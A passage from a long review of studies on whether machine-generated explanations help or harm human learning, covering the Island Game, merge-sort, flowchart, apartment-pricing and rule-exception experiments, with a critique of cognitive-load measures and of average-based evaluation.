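| Win in one move | 9 of 28 | 8 of 24 | 6 of 6 | 9 of 12 |
| Win in two moves | 1 of 33 | 2 of 37 | 1 of 9 | 9 of 23 |
| Win in three moves | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 19 |

In 86 attempts, nobody gave a high-quality description of a three-move win. Online participants seldom mentioned more than one of the rule's four conditions about pairs, and students seldom mentioned more than two. The more conditions a description covered, the more often the move was right. This could be because people who understand the rule play better, or because more motivated participants tend to write fuller answers and choose more carefully.

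Ai and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved people's descriptions of two-move wins. Among online participants, the evidence for this is one extra description. The gap among students is larger, but it comes from only four students without explanations and nine with them, who each gave several descriptions.

The written answers also provide a rough check on the harm. Of the three-move answers that online participants described, 15 of 29 were wrong in the explanation group and 14 of 29 in the comparison group. The researchers chose mistakes first when deciding which answers to ask about, which lowers both groups' accuracy and can hide a difference between them. Still, if the explanations had badly damaged these participants' three-move play, we would expect a larger difference in the number of mistakes the researchers found to ask about.

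People chose the right move about half the time in positions they could not explain, partly because some three-move positions are easy to guess. If X holds the centre and O the middle of an edge, six of the seven free squares lead to a forced win, but if X and O are in opposite corners, only two do. Scores on five questions therefore depend a good deal on which positions the researchers picked, and a right answer is poor evidence that someone has understood the rule.

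Participants can also miss a win even when they know what one looks like. One participant, playing Blue, could have won at once by completing Island 1 but instead took a territory on Island 3 to stop the opponent from completing that island. From this one move, Metagol produced a rule for blocking the opponent. The researchers suggest that a program could use rules inferred from a learner's moves to diagnose mistakes and choose explanations that correct them.

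### Earlier trials and excluded participants

Before inventing the Island Game, the researchers ran three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses. The participants were undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school, and people recruited online. None found a consistent effect. The researchers thought this was because the adults already knew the game too well to improve much, and because the amount of information overwhelmed the pupils' limited attention.

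Familiarity was a good reason to change the game, but it explains only why the explanations did not help. People who start with high scores have plenty of room to get worse, yet the explanations did not consistently lower their scores. People who already have a strategy that works may ignore an explanation or check it against what they know. In that case, the harm would be limited to people who are new to a task. The Island Game result may also be partly luck, since researchers who run several experiments are more likely to see a striking result in at least one.

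The researchers selected participants by their scores from before the training because they wanted to leave out people who had no room to improve and people who struggled with the interface. The explanations could not have affected those scores, so the selection does not in itself favour either group. But the main analysis covers only people with middling scores and leaves out 32 of the original 90. The explanations may have worked differently for people who started with the highest or lowest scores. The researchers report no comparison for all 90, which would have shown whether the results depend on the cut-off.

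The student experiment adds almost nothing because too few people remained for a sensible comparison. Several students left partway through, and after the same selection by starting score, the group without explanations had 2 people and the group with them had 7. The researchers acknowledge that they observed no explanatory effect among the students and that the decline in the explanation group was not significant. Even so, their discussion cites the students' chart alongside the online participants' chart as evidence that the three-move explanations were harmful.

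### Why play may have got worse

If the explanations did cause the decline, the reason may be that participants learned only part of the three-move rule, as Ai and colleagues think. The participants' written descriptions fit this interpretation well, since most people mentioned no more than one or two of the rule's conditions.

But knowing only part of the rule does not by itself make someone play worse. Every move the full rule allows makes exactly one pair, so a player who remembers only to make one pair will not rule out any of them. With X and O in opposite corners, four of the seven free squares give X one pair, and two of those four win. A player who picked at random among those four would be right half the time, compared with two times in seven for a player who picked among all seven.

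Partial knowledge can have done harm only if it replaced something better than guessing. Participants may have stopped working out what would happen next because they thought they had a rule for it, much as preschoolers explored a toy less after an adult had shown them how it worked. They may also have confused the rules with each other. The two-move rule requires two pairs, but in a three-move position Blue holds only one territory, and no single move can turn that into two pairs. Anyone who looked for such a move would have had to guess. Both accounts are inferences that the experiment did not test.

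The display may also have lowered play. An explanation has to show more boards and comments when the win is further away, so the longest rule came with the most to look at. Readers had to match comments about islands and resources to an unfamiliar map while keeping track of moves not yet made. Searching between text and example also held back the optics students. The researchers combined pictures with words to help beginners, but they did not test either on its own. If the display caused the drop in play, a clearer layout could make the same rule harmless.

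Fatigue is a less likely cause. The explanation group had more to read before the final test, and three-move questions demand the most concentration, but tired people should also have done worse on two-move wins, where this group outscored the other. Fatigue could still explain the results if it affected only the hardest questions, or if the two-move explanations helped enough to outweigh it. It becomes more likely if the p-value of 0.005 compares the explanation group with its own earlier scores, because the comparison group may then have tired and declined just as much.

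Additional groups could help separate these causes. One group could read sham explanations, which would show how much of the decline comes from reading itself. Another could study the same three-move rule in a simpler display. A third could master the two-move rule before seeing the three-move rule, which would make the longer rule easier to learn if its length is the problem.

Ai and colleagues suggested teaching complicated strategies in smaller pieces. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tried this with merge sort, which puts items in order by repeatedly merging smaller sorted collections. Their participants had no background in programming. Learning to merge before learning to sort led to better results than the reverse order, and participants who also saw explanations adapted their sorting strategies in ways that improved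 their performance. The effect of teaching order makes the partial-learning account more plausible, because it suggests that people cope better with a long procedure when they already know one of its parts. The support is indirect, since sorting is a different task and the experiment did not test whether breaking up the three-move rule would stop it from doing harm. In a doctoral thesis on this line of work, *Effects of machine-learned logic theories on human comprehension in machine-human teaching*, Ai still describes the theory of which rules help people as preliminary.

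## Checking the explanation's size and cost before testing people

Testing people is slow and expensive, so an assessor with several drafts of an explanation would like to discard the worst beforehand. If people got worse at the Island Game because they learned only part of a long rule, measuring the rule first might have predicted the harm.

### What overloads a learner

Educational psychologists began developing cognitive load theory in the late 1980s to explain why some teaching material is hard to learn from. They started from the idea that people learn badly when a task requires more working memory than they have.

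Some of the load comes from the subject itself. Psychologists call this intrinsic load, and it grows with the number of pieces of information the learner has to combine. A learner can take foreign vocabulary one word at a time, so even a long list puts little strain on working memory. Word order is harder, even in a short lesson, because the learner has to consider several words together. Poor presentation adds extraneous load, as the separate text did for the optics students. Many versions of the theory also include germane load, the useful effort put into learning.

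An explanation's length is a poor measure of its difficulty. A page of unconnected facts can be easier to understand than one sentence with four conditions that depend on each other.

Load also depends on the reader. A practised noughts-and-crosses player recognises two pairs as a single threat, while a beginner has to check several lines. An assessor can count the pieces of information in a text, but needs a knowledge test or the judgement of someone who teaches such readers to find out which pieces those readers will treat as one.

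### A limit on the size of a rule

Ai and colleagues tried to quantify similar ideas. They propose a "cognitive window", the conjecture that an explanation helps only if its rule is small enough to learn and takes less effort to apply than solving the problem directly. They predict harm if the rule is too large, and no benefit if it saves no effort. In their merge-sort study, they relate the idea to Donald Michie's "human window", which describes programs that suit people because they balance demands on memory against demands on calculation.

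To measure a rule's size, they start from the program the machine learned. It consists of clauses, each of which has a conclusion and the conditions for reaching it. The two-move rule has two clauses:

- A move wins in two if it leads to a strong position.
- A position is strong if you have exactly two pairs and your opponent has none.

The three-move rule has five clauses of its own and relies on both of these, which makes seven.

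The researchers then estimate the hypothesis space, which here means all the programs of that length a learner would have to choose among:

m^n × p^((1 + j)n)

- n is the number of clauses.
- m is the number of templates, or patterns that a clause can follow. One template is "a move has property A if it leads to a position with property B".
- p is the number of concepts available to fill the gaps in a template.
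- j is the largest number of conditions in a clause. The 1 stands for the conclusion, so a clause has up to 1 + j gaps.

In the Island Game, each clause follows one of four templates and has at most two conditions. Each clause has three gaps, and each gap can be filled with one of two concepts, making a move or counting pairs, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible clauses. There are therefore 32² = 2^10 = 1,024 possible programs of two clauses, 2^20 (about a million) of four, and 2^35 (about 34 billion) of seven.

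Ai and colleagues set the search bound at the largest number of clauses that everyone in a group can understand, which they put at two for the online participants and four for the students. By their measure, the hypothesis space of the three-move rule is more than 30 million times the size the online participants could manage.

These numbers add nothing to the prediction. m, p and j are the same for the rule and for the limit, so the comparison depends only on whether seven clauses is more than two or four. The value of p is also debatable. In the game study, the researchers counted only the two concepts that players already knew, but in the merge-sort study they also counted the names of the rules that people were learning. If they had done the same for the game, p would have been nine, and the estimate for seven clauses would have risen from 34 billion to nearly two trillion trillion.

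In an early program for chess endgames, other researchers instead limited each definition to seven clauses, give or take two, because psychologists had estimated that short-term memory holds about seven items. The three-move rule would have been within this limit.

It is also unclear why the hypothesis space should matter to someone reading an explanation. A person with only examples must search for a rule that fits them, but an explanation is supposed to make that search unnecessary. The assumption that the hypothesis space matters is more plausible for the Island Game than elsewhere, because participants read brief comments on particular moves and had to work out the general rule themselves. An explanation that stated the whole rule might be much easier to learn than the formula implies.

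### The cost of applying a rule

A rule that is small enough to learn can still be hard to use, so Ai and colleagues also define a cognitive cost, which counts the symbols a person must handle when applying a rule to a case. A concept's name, an unknown, and the final verdict of "true" or "false" each count as 1, and a number or mark counts as 1 per character. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10, with 1 for its label and 9 for its squares, including the empty ones.

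Their worked example is a single move. X holds the top left, top middle and centre squares, and O holds the top right and both bottom corners. X then takes the bottom middle.

| Step | Symbols | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what position a move could lead to | "move" (1), current board (10), unknown board (1) | 12 |
| Find an answer | "move" (1), current board (10), new board (10) | 21 |
| Confirm it | "true" (1) | 1 |
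| Total | | 34 |

The move happens to complete the middle column and win the game, but noticing this would cost extra.

The cost bound compares the explained rule with a solution that uses the fewest possible concepts. For this game, that is the strategy MIGO learned, which requires only making moves and recognising a win. If applying the explained rule takes at least as much mental work, Ai and colleagues predict that explaining it will bring no benefit.

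The same counting rules show how much less mental work a player does by counting pairs instead of imagining the opponent's replies. Suppose X has just taken a third corner and now has two pairs, with four squares still free. Under MIGO's rule, the player confirms that this was a winning move by imagining each of O's four replies, checking that none of them wins, and finding a winning answer to each. An imagined move counts as 21 and a check for a win counts as 11, so eight moves and eight checks add up to at least 256. Under MIPlain's rule, the player asks only whether X has two pairs and whether O has none. Each question counts as 13, for a total of 26. Ai and colleagues don't publish these totals, but they follow from the counting rules.

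However, they leave out the work of counting the pairs. For a question about pairs, the total is 13 whether the player can see the lines on a grid or has to compare labels across three islands, and whether the player is an expert or a beginner. Layout and familiarity, both central to cognitive load theory, have no effect on the total.

### How strong the evidence is

Ai and colleagues used limits of two and four clauses to explain why three-move play got worse in their experiment, but they took those limits from the same experiment. They based them on participants' written descriptions of three-move wins. Online participants seldom described more than one condition about pairs, and students seldom described more than two. The first of these conditions appears in the program's second clause and the next in its fourth, which is presumably why the limits were two and four clauses. To make a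 real prediction, the researchers would have to measure the limit in one group of people and test it on another.

The experiment also tested only rules with one, two and seven clauses, none of them close to the limit, so the online results would fit any limit from two to six. And people may understand more than they can write down, especially when typing answers at the end of a long online session.

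The evidence for the cost bound is weaker. For one-move wins, MIPlain and MIGO learned the same rule, to complete a line, so the costs were equal and the researchers predicted no benefit. They found no significant benefit and recorded the prediction as confirmed. But an experiment with 29 people per group can easily miss a real effect, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that there was none. A simpler reason to expect no benefit is that everyone had already learned how to win, so the explanation added nothing new.

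### Teaching the parts first

If a rule is too large, one remedy is to teach it in parts. Cognitive load theorists recommend this for material with many connected pieces, although learners eventually have to put them together.

In the merge-sort study, Ai and colleagues asked people to put fruits in order of weight, using a balance that compares two at a time. Merging combines two ordered rows into one. The person compares the first fruit in each row, moves the lighter one to a new row, and repeats this until one row is empty, then adds what is left of the other row to the end of the new one. For example, merge sort turns the weights 4, 6, 5, 2 into the rows (4, 6) and (2, 5), then merges them into 2, 4, 5, 6.

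The researchers expected sorting to be easier to learn for people who already knew how to merge. If merging is available as a concept, the sorting program needs three clauses and draws on eight concepts, compared with five clauses and six concepts if it isn't. The researchers made a simplified comparison of the hypothesis spaces by raising the number of concepts to the power of the number of clauses. The space is smaller for people who learn merging first (8³ = 512) than for people who don't (6⁵ = 7,776).

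The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 whose scores on a test of abstract reasoning were within one standard deviation of the average. Participants learned either merging or sorting first, and half of each group saw explanations of merging. The researchers scored answers by how closely they matched the correct order. Participants who learned merging first scored significantly higher on sorting (F = 10.4, p = .001, where F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them). The explanations did not significantly affect scores on either task or the benefit of learning merging first.

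Part of the advantage could come from timing. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who learned merging first had just practised sorting, while the others had practised it before merging. The researchers acknowledge that their design could not rule out that the order of the material affected how well people remembered it.

They also predicted that explanations of merging would not help, because the explained rule used only the concepts that merging requires. They repeated the earlier mistake by counting the lack of a significant effect as support for the cost bound.

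The researchers found more encouraging signs in how people sorted. Among the 20 who learned merging first and saw explanations, the number using a method like quick sort, an efficient way of dividing a list into smaller lists, rose from 7 in training to 13 in the test. Answers that used it scored higher than the group's other answers. But among people who learned sorting first and saw no explanations, the number using insertion sort, which puts each new item into its place in a growing row, rose from 7 to 18, and these answers scored higher too. People evidently improve their methods without explanations, so the first group's change is weak evidence that the explanations helped.

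The study gives some support for teaching the parts of a procedure first, but it cannot show that this prevents harm, because none of its explanations measurably harmed anyone.

### Strategies short enough for a flowchart

Another remedy is to replace a machine's strategy with a simpler one that works nearly as well. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder did this in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (2020) for a game in which a monkey climbs a tree. The tree has six routes, with a hidden gain or loss at each of 12 points. Players can pay a dollar of game money to reveal any point before choosing a route, so they have to decide where to look and when to stop.

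The researchers computed the best strategy and recorded examples of it in use. Their algorithm grouped similar examples and searched for a short rule that described as many of them as possible, dropping groups that fit poorly. It accepted a rule only if it scored well enough compared with the best strategy. The researchers then chose the smallest result and translated it by hand into a flowchart of questions.

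They did this for three versions of the game. When the largest gains and losses are at the ends of the routes, players following the flowchart check the ends until they find the highest possible reward, then go. When they are at the beginning, players check the three nearest points and go. When gains and losses are the same size everywhere, the flowchart is more complicated. Players check points along the most promising route until they find a 10, look at the two points above it, and then decide whether to stop or keep searching.

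| Largest gains and losses | Flowchart's score, as a share of the best strategy's | Median score without flowchart | Median score with flowchart | Median agreement with flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the ends | 98% | 33.25 | 36.80 | 74% |
| At the beginning | 94% | 22.85 | 24.45 | 66% |
| Same everywhere | 75% | 4.00 | 6.20 | 54% |

The last column shows how closely people who had the flowchart followed it when choosing which points to reveal. They followed the complicated flowchart least closely, as expected if size matters. Yet it produced the largest gain relative to what was possible, raising the median score from 43% to 66% of the best strategy's. A rule that people follow imperfectly can still help if they would otherwise do badly. The smallest gain, which was not significant (p = 0.14), came in the version where people's natural habit of checking the nearest rewards first already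 worked well. For these flowcharts, people's unaided performance was a better guide to the benefit than complexity.

Participants had the flowchart throughout the test, so the results show how well people perform with a flowchart rather than what they learn from one. The researchers also paid the flowchart groups for following the flowchart and the other groups according to their scores, so their incentives differed. Participants trained for much longer on the complicated flowchart, with sessions averaging 51 minutes. But in a fourth experiment with much shorter sessions, people with the complicated flowchart still outscored those who received feedback on their moves.

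### When more information makes judgement worse

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the strongest evidence that showing people more can harm their judgement. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, and most of these people had a model's help. The researchers varied whether the model used two facts about an apartment or eight, and whether people could see its formula, such as $350,000 for each bathroom plus $1,000 for each square foot. Everyone with a model saw the same prediction for nearly every apartment.

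People who saw the two-fact formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. The researchers had expected them to also follow those predictions more closely, but found no significant difference. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's price was far too high. People who could see a formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result. In both experiments, people who saw the eight-fact formula made the worst price estimates for ordinary apartments, though the researchers noticed this only afterwards.

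Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers overloaded people and kept them from noticing the odd combination of rooms. In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before seeing the model, and the researchers no longer found that the formula made people worse at correcting the model. In the fourth, the harm returned, but it was not significant among people who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual.

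Both results suggest that people overlooked something, but overload is not the only possible reason. The fourth experiment used only the two-fact model, whose formula seems short enough to hold in mind. People may have looked at the formula instead of the apartment. If so, even a very short explanation can draw attention away from the evidence that the machine is wrong.

Some claims of overload rest on people's opinions of explanations. Ferguson, Franklin and Lagnado (2022), in *Explanations that backfire*, asked 573 people to judge explanations of AI systems that prioritise patients for treatment or forecast reoffending. Simple explanations had stronger effects on trust and understanding than detailed ones, and the researchers discuss information overload as a reason. These judgements do not show that the detailed explanations led anyone to a worse decision.

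Shortening an explanation can also make it less accurate. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that accurate explanations of complex models overload their readers, while simplified ones leave out or misrepresent what the model does and give a false sense of understanding. They consider this paradox unavoidable for such models. The flowcharts partly address the problem for tasks with a score, because the designer can measure how much the simplification loses. In the monkey game, the losses were 2%, 6% and 25%. No comparable figure exists for the paragraph a language model writes to justify its answer.

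### A checklist and its limits

An assessor can do most of these checks before recruiting participants for the main test. Some come from the researchers named, and the others are inferences from the evidence above.

1. Write the rule as separate clauses and count them, as Ai and colleagues propose. Find out how many clauses similar readers can learn by testing people who will not take part in the main test (inferred).
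2. Count how many conditions readers must consider together, and how many future steps they must imagine because the explanation does not show them (inferred from cognitive load theory).
3. Compare the effort of applying the rule with the effort of solving the problem directly, as Ai and colleagues propose. The comparison should use the method that readers would really choose, which may be neither the simplest nor a good one (inferred).
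4. Check that readers already know every concept in the rule, and teach any they don't know first. The merge-sort study supports this order of teaching, but does not show that it prevents harm (inferred).
5. Put words next to the part of the example they describe, so that readers don't have to search (inferred from the optics experiment).
6. If the explanation simplifies the machine's strategy, calculate how well someone would do by following the simplified version exactly, as Skirzyński and colleagues did.
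7. Identify unusual cases that the explanation might lead people to overlook. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning people about such cases and asking for their own estimate before they see the model's.

No published threshold separates a safe result from a dangerous one on any of these checks, and in the known cases the checks would often mislead. They would flag the three-move rule, but also the complicated flowchart, which helped people, and the wordy explanations in the circuit experiment, which did no demonstrable harm. The two-fact price formula would pass easily, although it made people worse at correcting the model's mistake. The checks can help decide which draft to revise or test first, but a draft that passes them all can still be harmful.

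## Including cases that break the explained rule

A short, accurate and easy-to-follow explanation can still lead people to wrong answers if they apply it to cases it doesn't fit. A child who has learned that English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", which is true of most verbs, may start saying "goed" and "runned". A test with only regular verbs would miss these errors and show only improvement. To find this kind of harm, an assessor has to deliberately include cases that break the rule.

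### Why explaining favours broad patterns

*The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (Williams and Lombrozo, 2010) starts from a philosophical theory that explaining something means showing that it is an instance of a general pattern. For example, catching a germ explains Bob's cold because germs generally make people ill. If explanations need patterns, people who try to explain something will look for a pattern and prefer one that covers as many cases as possible.

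They tested this with the eight robots described earlier. Feet correctly indicated the type of all eight robots, while the more obvious body shape worked for only six. In the first experiment, 75 people explained why each robot belonged to its type and another 75 described each robot. Of those who explained, 26 reported the foot rule and 14 the body-shape rule. Of those who described, 6 reported the foot rule and 40 the body-shape rule. The people who described the robots mentioned feet more often than those who explained, so paying attention to the feet was not enough to reveal the rule.

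In the second experiment, people either explained or thought aloud about two of the robots, with a picture of all eight in front of them. The foot rule appeared in 48 of 120 reports from people who explained and 16 of 120 from people who thought aloud. Explaining helped even when both robots fitted the body-shape rule, so people can start looking for a broader rule without puzzling over an exception.

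However, people who explained in the first experiment were worse at telling most of the robots they had studied from similar new ones. The difference was significant only among people who had reported neither rule, which suggests that explaining itself caused it, rather than finding a rule that made the details unnecessary. Losing the details did no harm with the robots because there was a perfect rule to find.

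### When the pattern has exceptions

If explaining makes people look for broad patterns and neglect details, it should hurt them when the pattern is imperfect and the details matter. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested this prediction in two experiments in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013).

In the first, 240 people at the University of California, Berkeley, learned to sort ten vehicles into two types, "Dax" and "Kez". Each description gave a colour that no other vehicle had, a feature that suggested a cold or a hot climate, such as "heavily insulated" or "drives in jungles", and three irrelevant facts. Participants could learn the types by memorising the ten colours or by noticing that Daxes suit cold places and Kezes hot ones. They guessed each vehicle's type, saw the right answer, and then had seven seconds to study the vehicle's description. Meanwhile, half explained aloud why the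 vehicle might be of that type, and the other half said whatever they were thinking. They repeated the ten vehicles until they got all ten right in one round or had completed 15 rounds.

For half of the participants, the climate pattern held for every vehicle. For the other half, it failed for two of the ten vehicles in each round, and those two changed from round to round. Anyone in this second group who relied on climate alone would have got eight out of ten right every time, while the colours always gave the right answer. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder give the figures in an earlier account of the experiment, *Why does explaining help learning?* (2010).

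| | No exceptions: explained | No exceptions: thought aloud | Two exceptions: explained | Two exceptions: thought aloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got all ten right in one round | 93% | 88% | 48% | 75% |
| Average number of rounds | 6.9 | 7.9 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Reported the climate pattern | 62% | 43% | 28% | 10% |
| Reported the colours | 37% | 57% | 45% | 70% |
| Accuracy when shown only a climate feature | 83% | 74% | 70% | 60% |
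| Accuracy when shown only a colour | 78% | 83% | 81% | 89% |

When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the people who explained never got all ten vehicles right, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When the pattern had no exceptions, people who explained learned slightly faster, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.16). This experiment therefore gives better evidence that explaining harms learning than that it helps.

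The researchers also created vehicles with the colour of one type and the climate feature of the other. Among participants who had seen exceptions, those who thought aloud classified these vehicles by colour 83% of the time, while those who explained did so 63% of the time, although colour had always matched the type.

The researchers did not randomly assign participants to the versions with and without exceptions, because they finished testing the first version before starting the second. Within each version, they randomly assigned participants to explain or to think aloud, and the harm appears in the comparison between those two groups. A computer error destroyed nearly all the recordings, so nobody could check what the participants had said.

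One objection is that people who are asked to explain may infer from the request that there is a pattern to find. In the second experiment, Williams and colleagues addressed this by telling the comparison group that they would have to explain later. The 164 participants learned whether each of ten imaginary people, identified by a name and a photograph, gave to charity rarely or frequently. Age and personality each predicted giving. For example, younger people and outgoing people rarely gave. In the version with exceptions, each pattern failed for two of the ten people. All participants went through the list five times and saw the right answer after each guess.

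When the patterns were perfect, explaining made no measurable difference to the number of errors (p = 0.73). When the patterns had exceptions, people who explained made more errors than the comparison group, by 0.54 standard deviations. If errors follow a bell curve, the average person who explained made more errors than about 70% of the comparison group. The error rates appear only in a chart.

Williams and colleagues counted errors on the exceptions separately. Participants who explained made significantly more of these errors than the comparison group, even in the fifth round, after four rounds of correction. For the people on the list who fitted both patterns, the increase in errors was smaller and not significant (p = 0.23). The difference between the two increases was borderline (p = 0.054), so explaining may have made the whole list somewhat harder to learn.

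An earlier version of the charity task gave a weaker result. In *Explaining drives the discovery of real and illusory patterns* (2011), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder report on the first 188 participants, who learned a list with only one pattern. In the first two rounds, those who explained tended to make more errors on the two exceptions, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.085). The difference shrank over the next two rounds, and tests after the learning phase showed no significant effect of explaining. Repeated correction can evidently undo some of the harm, but many people who read a machine's explanation never find out whether their later judgements were right.

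People may not find a rule satisfying if it comes with exceptions, though stating the exceptions is a natural remedy. In *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*, Kon and Lombrozo showed people eight imaginary creatures, some of which eat flies and some crabs. Snout direction predicted the diet of all eight, while habitat, the easier clue, predicted it for six. For some participants, the two exceptions to the habitat rule were both newborns, which are green and hatch in the opposite habitat, so "land means flies and water means crabs, except for newborns" also predicted all eight diets.

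In two experiments, people who explained were more likely than others to find the snout rule (p = 0.03 and 0.05), and the researchers found no sign that the newborn clause stopped them from looking for it. This evidence is weak because, in the first experiment, explaining had no significant effect when only participants who could use the clause were considered (p = 0.17). Still, it raises the possibility that readers will remember a machine's rule and forget its exceptions, which an assessor can check only by testing them on the exceptions.

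### What else explaining can push aside

Studies of students show the same trade-off in other subjects. Wylie, Koedinger and Mitamura worked with adults learning English, whose grammar has many exceptions. Learners who explained correct examples to themselves spent much longer on the material. They became better at stating the rules but no better at applying them, so a researcher who tested only whether they could state the rules would have concluded that the explanations helped.

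Explaining can also entrench a mistake. Kuhn and Katz asked children to predict the results of an experiment, and asked some of them to explain why they thought each factor would matter. The children's ideas were often wrong, and those who had explained their ideas were later worse at basing claims on evidence than those who had only made predictions. Siegler found that five-year-olds who explained their own answers before learning whether they were right did no better on new problems than those who explained nothing. Children who explained the correct solution to each problem solved many more new problems than either group.

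The wording of a prompt matters too, because it directs attention to some things at the expense of others. Berthold and colleagues gave college students an online course on tax law and asked some of them why each step was necessary. Those students understood the principles better, but they did fewer calculations while studying and were worse at carrying out the procedure. In *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, a study of 340 adults, people who committed to one framing of what they were explaining were less likely to discover other patterns that also predicted the outcome.

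Students who have trouble producing a correct explanation often gain nothing from trying. When Gerjets and colleagues asked students to explain probability examples that already came with an instructor's explanation, they did worse on new kinds of problems than students who only read the explanations.

These studies can help an assessor predict where harm is likely to go unnoticed. If an explanation concentrates on reasons, the test should include the procedure, and if it gives a rule, the test should include exceptions.

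### From explanations people produce to explanations they receive

In nearly all of these studies, people produced the explanations themselves. A machine-generated explanation gives people the pattern instead of having them look for it. Nobody has repeated the vehicle or charity experiments that way, so we don't know whether the results would be the same.

A ready-made rule may cause the same errors sooner. People who explained the vehicles went wrong because they relied on the climate pattern, and an explanation that states such a pattern would lead every reader to rely on it from the start. Alternatively, the search for a pattern may cause the errors. Participants had seven seconds to study each vehicle, so looking for a pattern left them less time to learn the colours. Readers who already have the pattern could use that time to learn the exceptions.

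The toy experiment by Bonawitz and colleagues supports the first possibility, because the children who explored less had received instruction. If they assumed the lesson was complete, a reader who is given a rule with no exceptions mentioned may also assume there are none. MIT News reports that the researchers found the same effect in children who only watched an adult teach another child. Instruction can therefore narrow exploration even when it is addressed to someone else, as a machine's explanation often is.

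The later experiment by Zsoldos and Király suggests the problem may be avoidable, since children who discovered a function before an adult confirmed it kept exploring. They still spent 53% of their playing time on that function, about as much as children who had received a demonstration with instruction (52%), so both groups evidently thought it was important. However, the researchers replaced ten children who could not or would not find a function themselves, so the groups that started by exploring may have included more adventurous children.

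### Readers who stretch a machine's explanation

More direct evidence comes from people reading explanations of real models. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, gave 200 people accurate explanations of two simple models. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it conveyed and one about something it left open. They did better on the first kind of statement with all four types of explanation. They best understood scores for the importance of each input and a map of the model's decisions, but they also over-interpreted these two types most often. People who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

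Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, looked at how this happens. They used a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit, and explained the score of an applicant called Alex in three ways:

- Importance scores show how much each fact about Alex raised or lowered the score.
- Curves show how the score would change if one fact changed and the others stayed the same.
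- A list of changes gives the smallest set of differences that would have produced a better score.

Each of these can show only some things about the model. For example, a steep curve shows that the score is sensitive to a fact, but not how much that fact contributed to Alex's score.

The researchers interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. All nine used the curves to rank the facts by their effect on Alex's score, and one reasoned that the steepest curve must belong to the most important fact. Seven assumed that the facts in the list of changes had mattered most. All nine also believed that the trends in Alex's curves held for other applicants, which the curves cannot establish. When the researchers put all three explanations on one screen, people often kept their mistaken readings and treated any apparent agreement between the explanations as confirmation.

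A larger experiment measured the problem in 316 people. Each participant studied either importance scores or curves for two applicants, then answered ten questions about two new applicants. Four of the questions could be answered from the explanation, and for the other six the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". Some participants used a chatbot while studying, but nobody had it during the test. One version of the chatbot pointed out when the explanation could not answer their question, and another also showed them a different explanation that could.

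| Share of correct responses | No chatbot | Chatbot that pointed out limits | Chatbot that also gave another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance scores, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Importance scores, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Without the chatbot, people who could read the information shown usually failed to notice what it left out. The low test scores may exaggerate the problem, because test questions seem to call for an answer and some people may have guessed despite having doubts. The chatbot may also have taught people to choose "cannot tell" more freely. But people who had used it with the importance scores also did better on the answerable questions, so they were not simply choosing "cannot tell" for every question.

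These studies show that people overgeneralise from machine explanations much as learners do from patterns they find themselves. They do not show harm in the sense defined earlier, because every participant had an explanation and was asked what it meant, not asked to decide new cases. The closest evidence of such harm is the apartment experiment, in which seeing the model's formula made people worse at correcting its price for an unusual apartment. Together, the evidence justifies testing for overgeneralisation whenever a machine explains a rule, but it is too indirect to predict how often testing will find it.

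### How an average can hide the harm

In an invented example, an insurer uses a model to decide which claims to inspect, and someone sums up the model for trainee clerks in one rule, "inspect claims above €5,000". The rule gives the right answer for 90 claims in every 100. The ten exceptions are mostly small claims from people who have already claimed several times that year. One group of trainees studies past claims with the right answers, and another studies the same claims and also reads the rule. Both groups then judge 100 new claims.

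| | Examples only | Examples and rule | Explanatory effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 claims that fit the rule | 63 right (70%) | 72 right (80%) | +10 points |
| 10 exceptions | 6 right (60%) | 2 right (20%) | −40 points |
| All 100 claims | 69 right (69%) | 74 right (74%) | +5 points |

The explanation raises the average by 5 points, so by the usual measure it helps. But trainees who read the rule miss eight of the ten exceptions, while those who did not read it miss four.

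The overall effect depends on how many exceptions the test contains. If q is the share of exceptions, and E_fit and E_exc are the effects on the two kinds of case, then:

E_ex = (1 − q) × E_fit + q × E_exc

With the trainees' results, the overall effect is 10 − 50q points, where q is the share of cases that are exceptions. It is +10 points in a test without exceptions, zero when a fifth of the cases are exceptions, and −15 when half are. Two assessors could test the same explanation on similar people and reach opposite conclusions because their tests included different shares of exceptions.

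Even with the right proportions of ordinary claims and exceptions, an average gives every mistake equal weight. Reading the rule leads to nine more correct decisions on ordinary claims and four fewer on exceptions. The insurer is therefore worse off if a mistake on an exception costs more than 2.25 times as much as a mistake on an ordinary claim. In medicine, the difference in seriousness can be far greater, as it would have been for the pneumonia patients with asthma.

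The Island Game results already gave a reason to report each kind of case separately, which here means measuring the effect of an explanation once for cases that fit the rule and once for exceptions. An assessor should call an explanation harmful for the exceptions if it lowers accuracy on them, whatever happens to average accuracy. This criterion is inferred from the experiments above. Williams and colleagues did not propose it, and separated the two kinds of case to understand how people learn. In the credit study, Xuan and colleagues make a similar recommendation that evaluations include questions the explanation cannot answer, allow "cannot tell" as a response, and score these questions separately.

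### Choosing the exceptions

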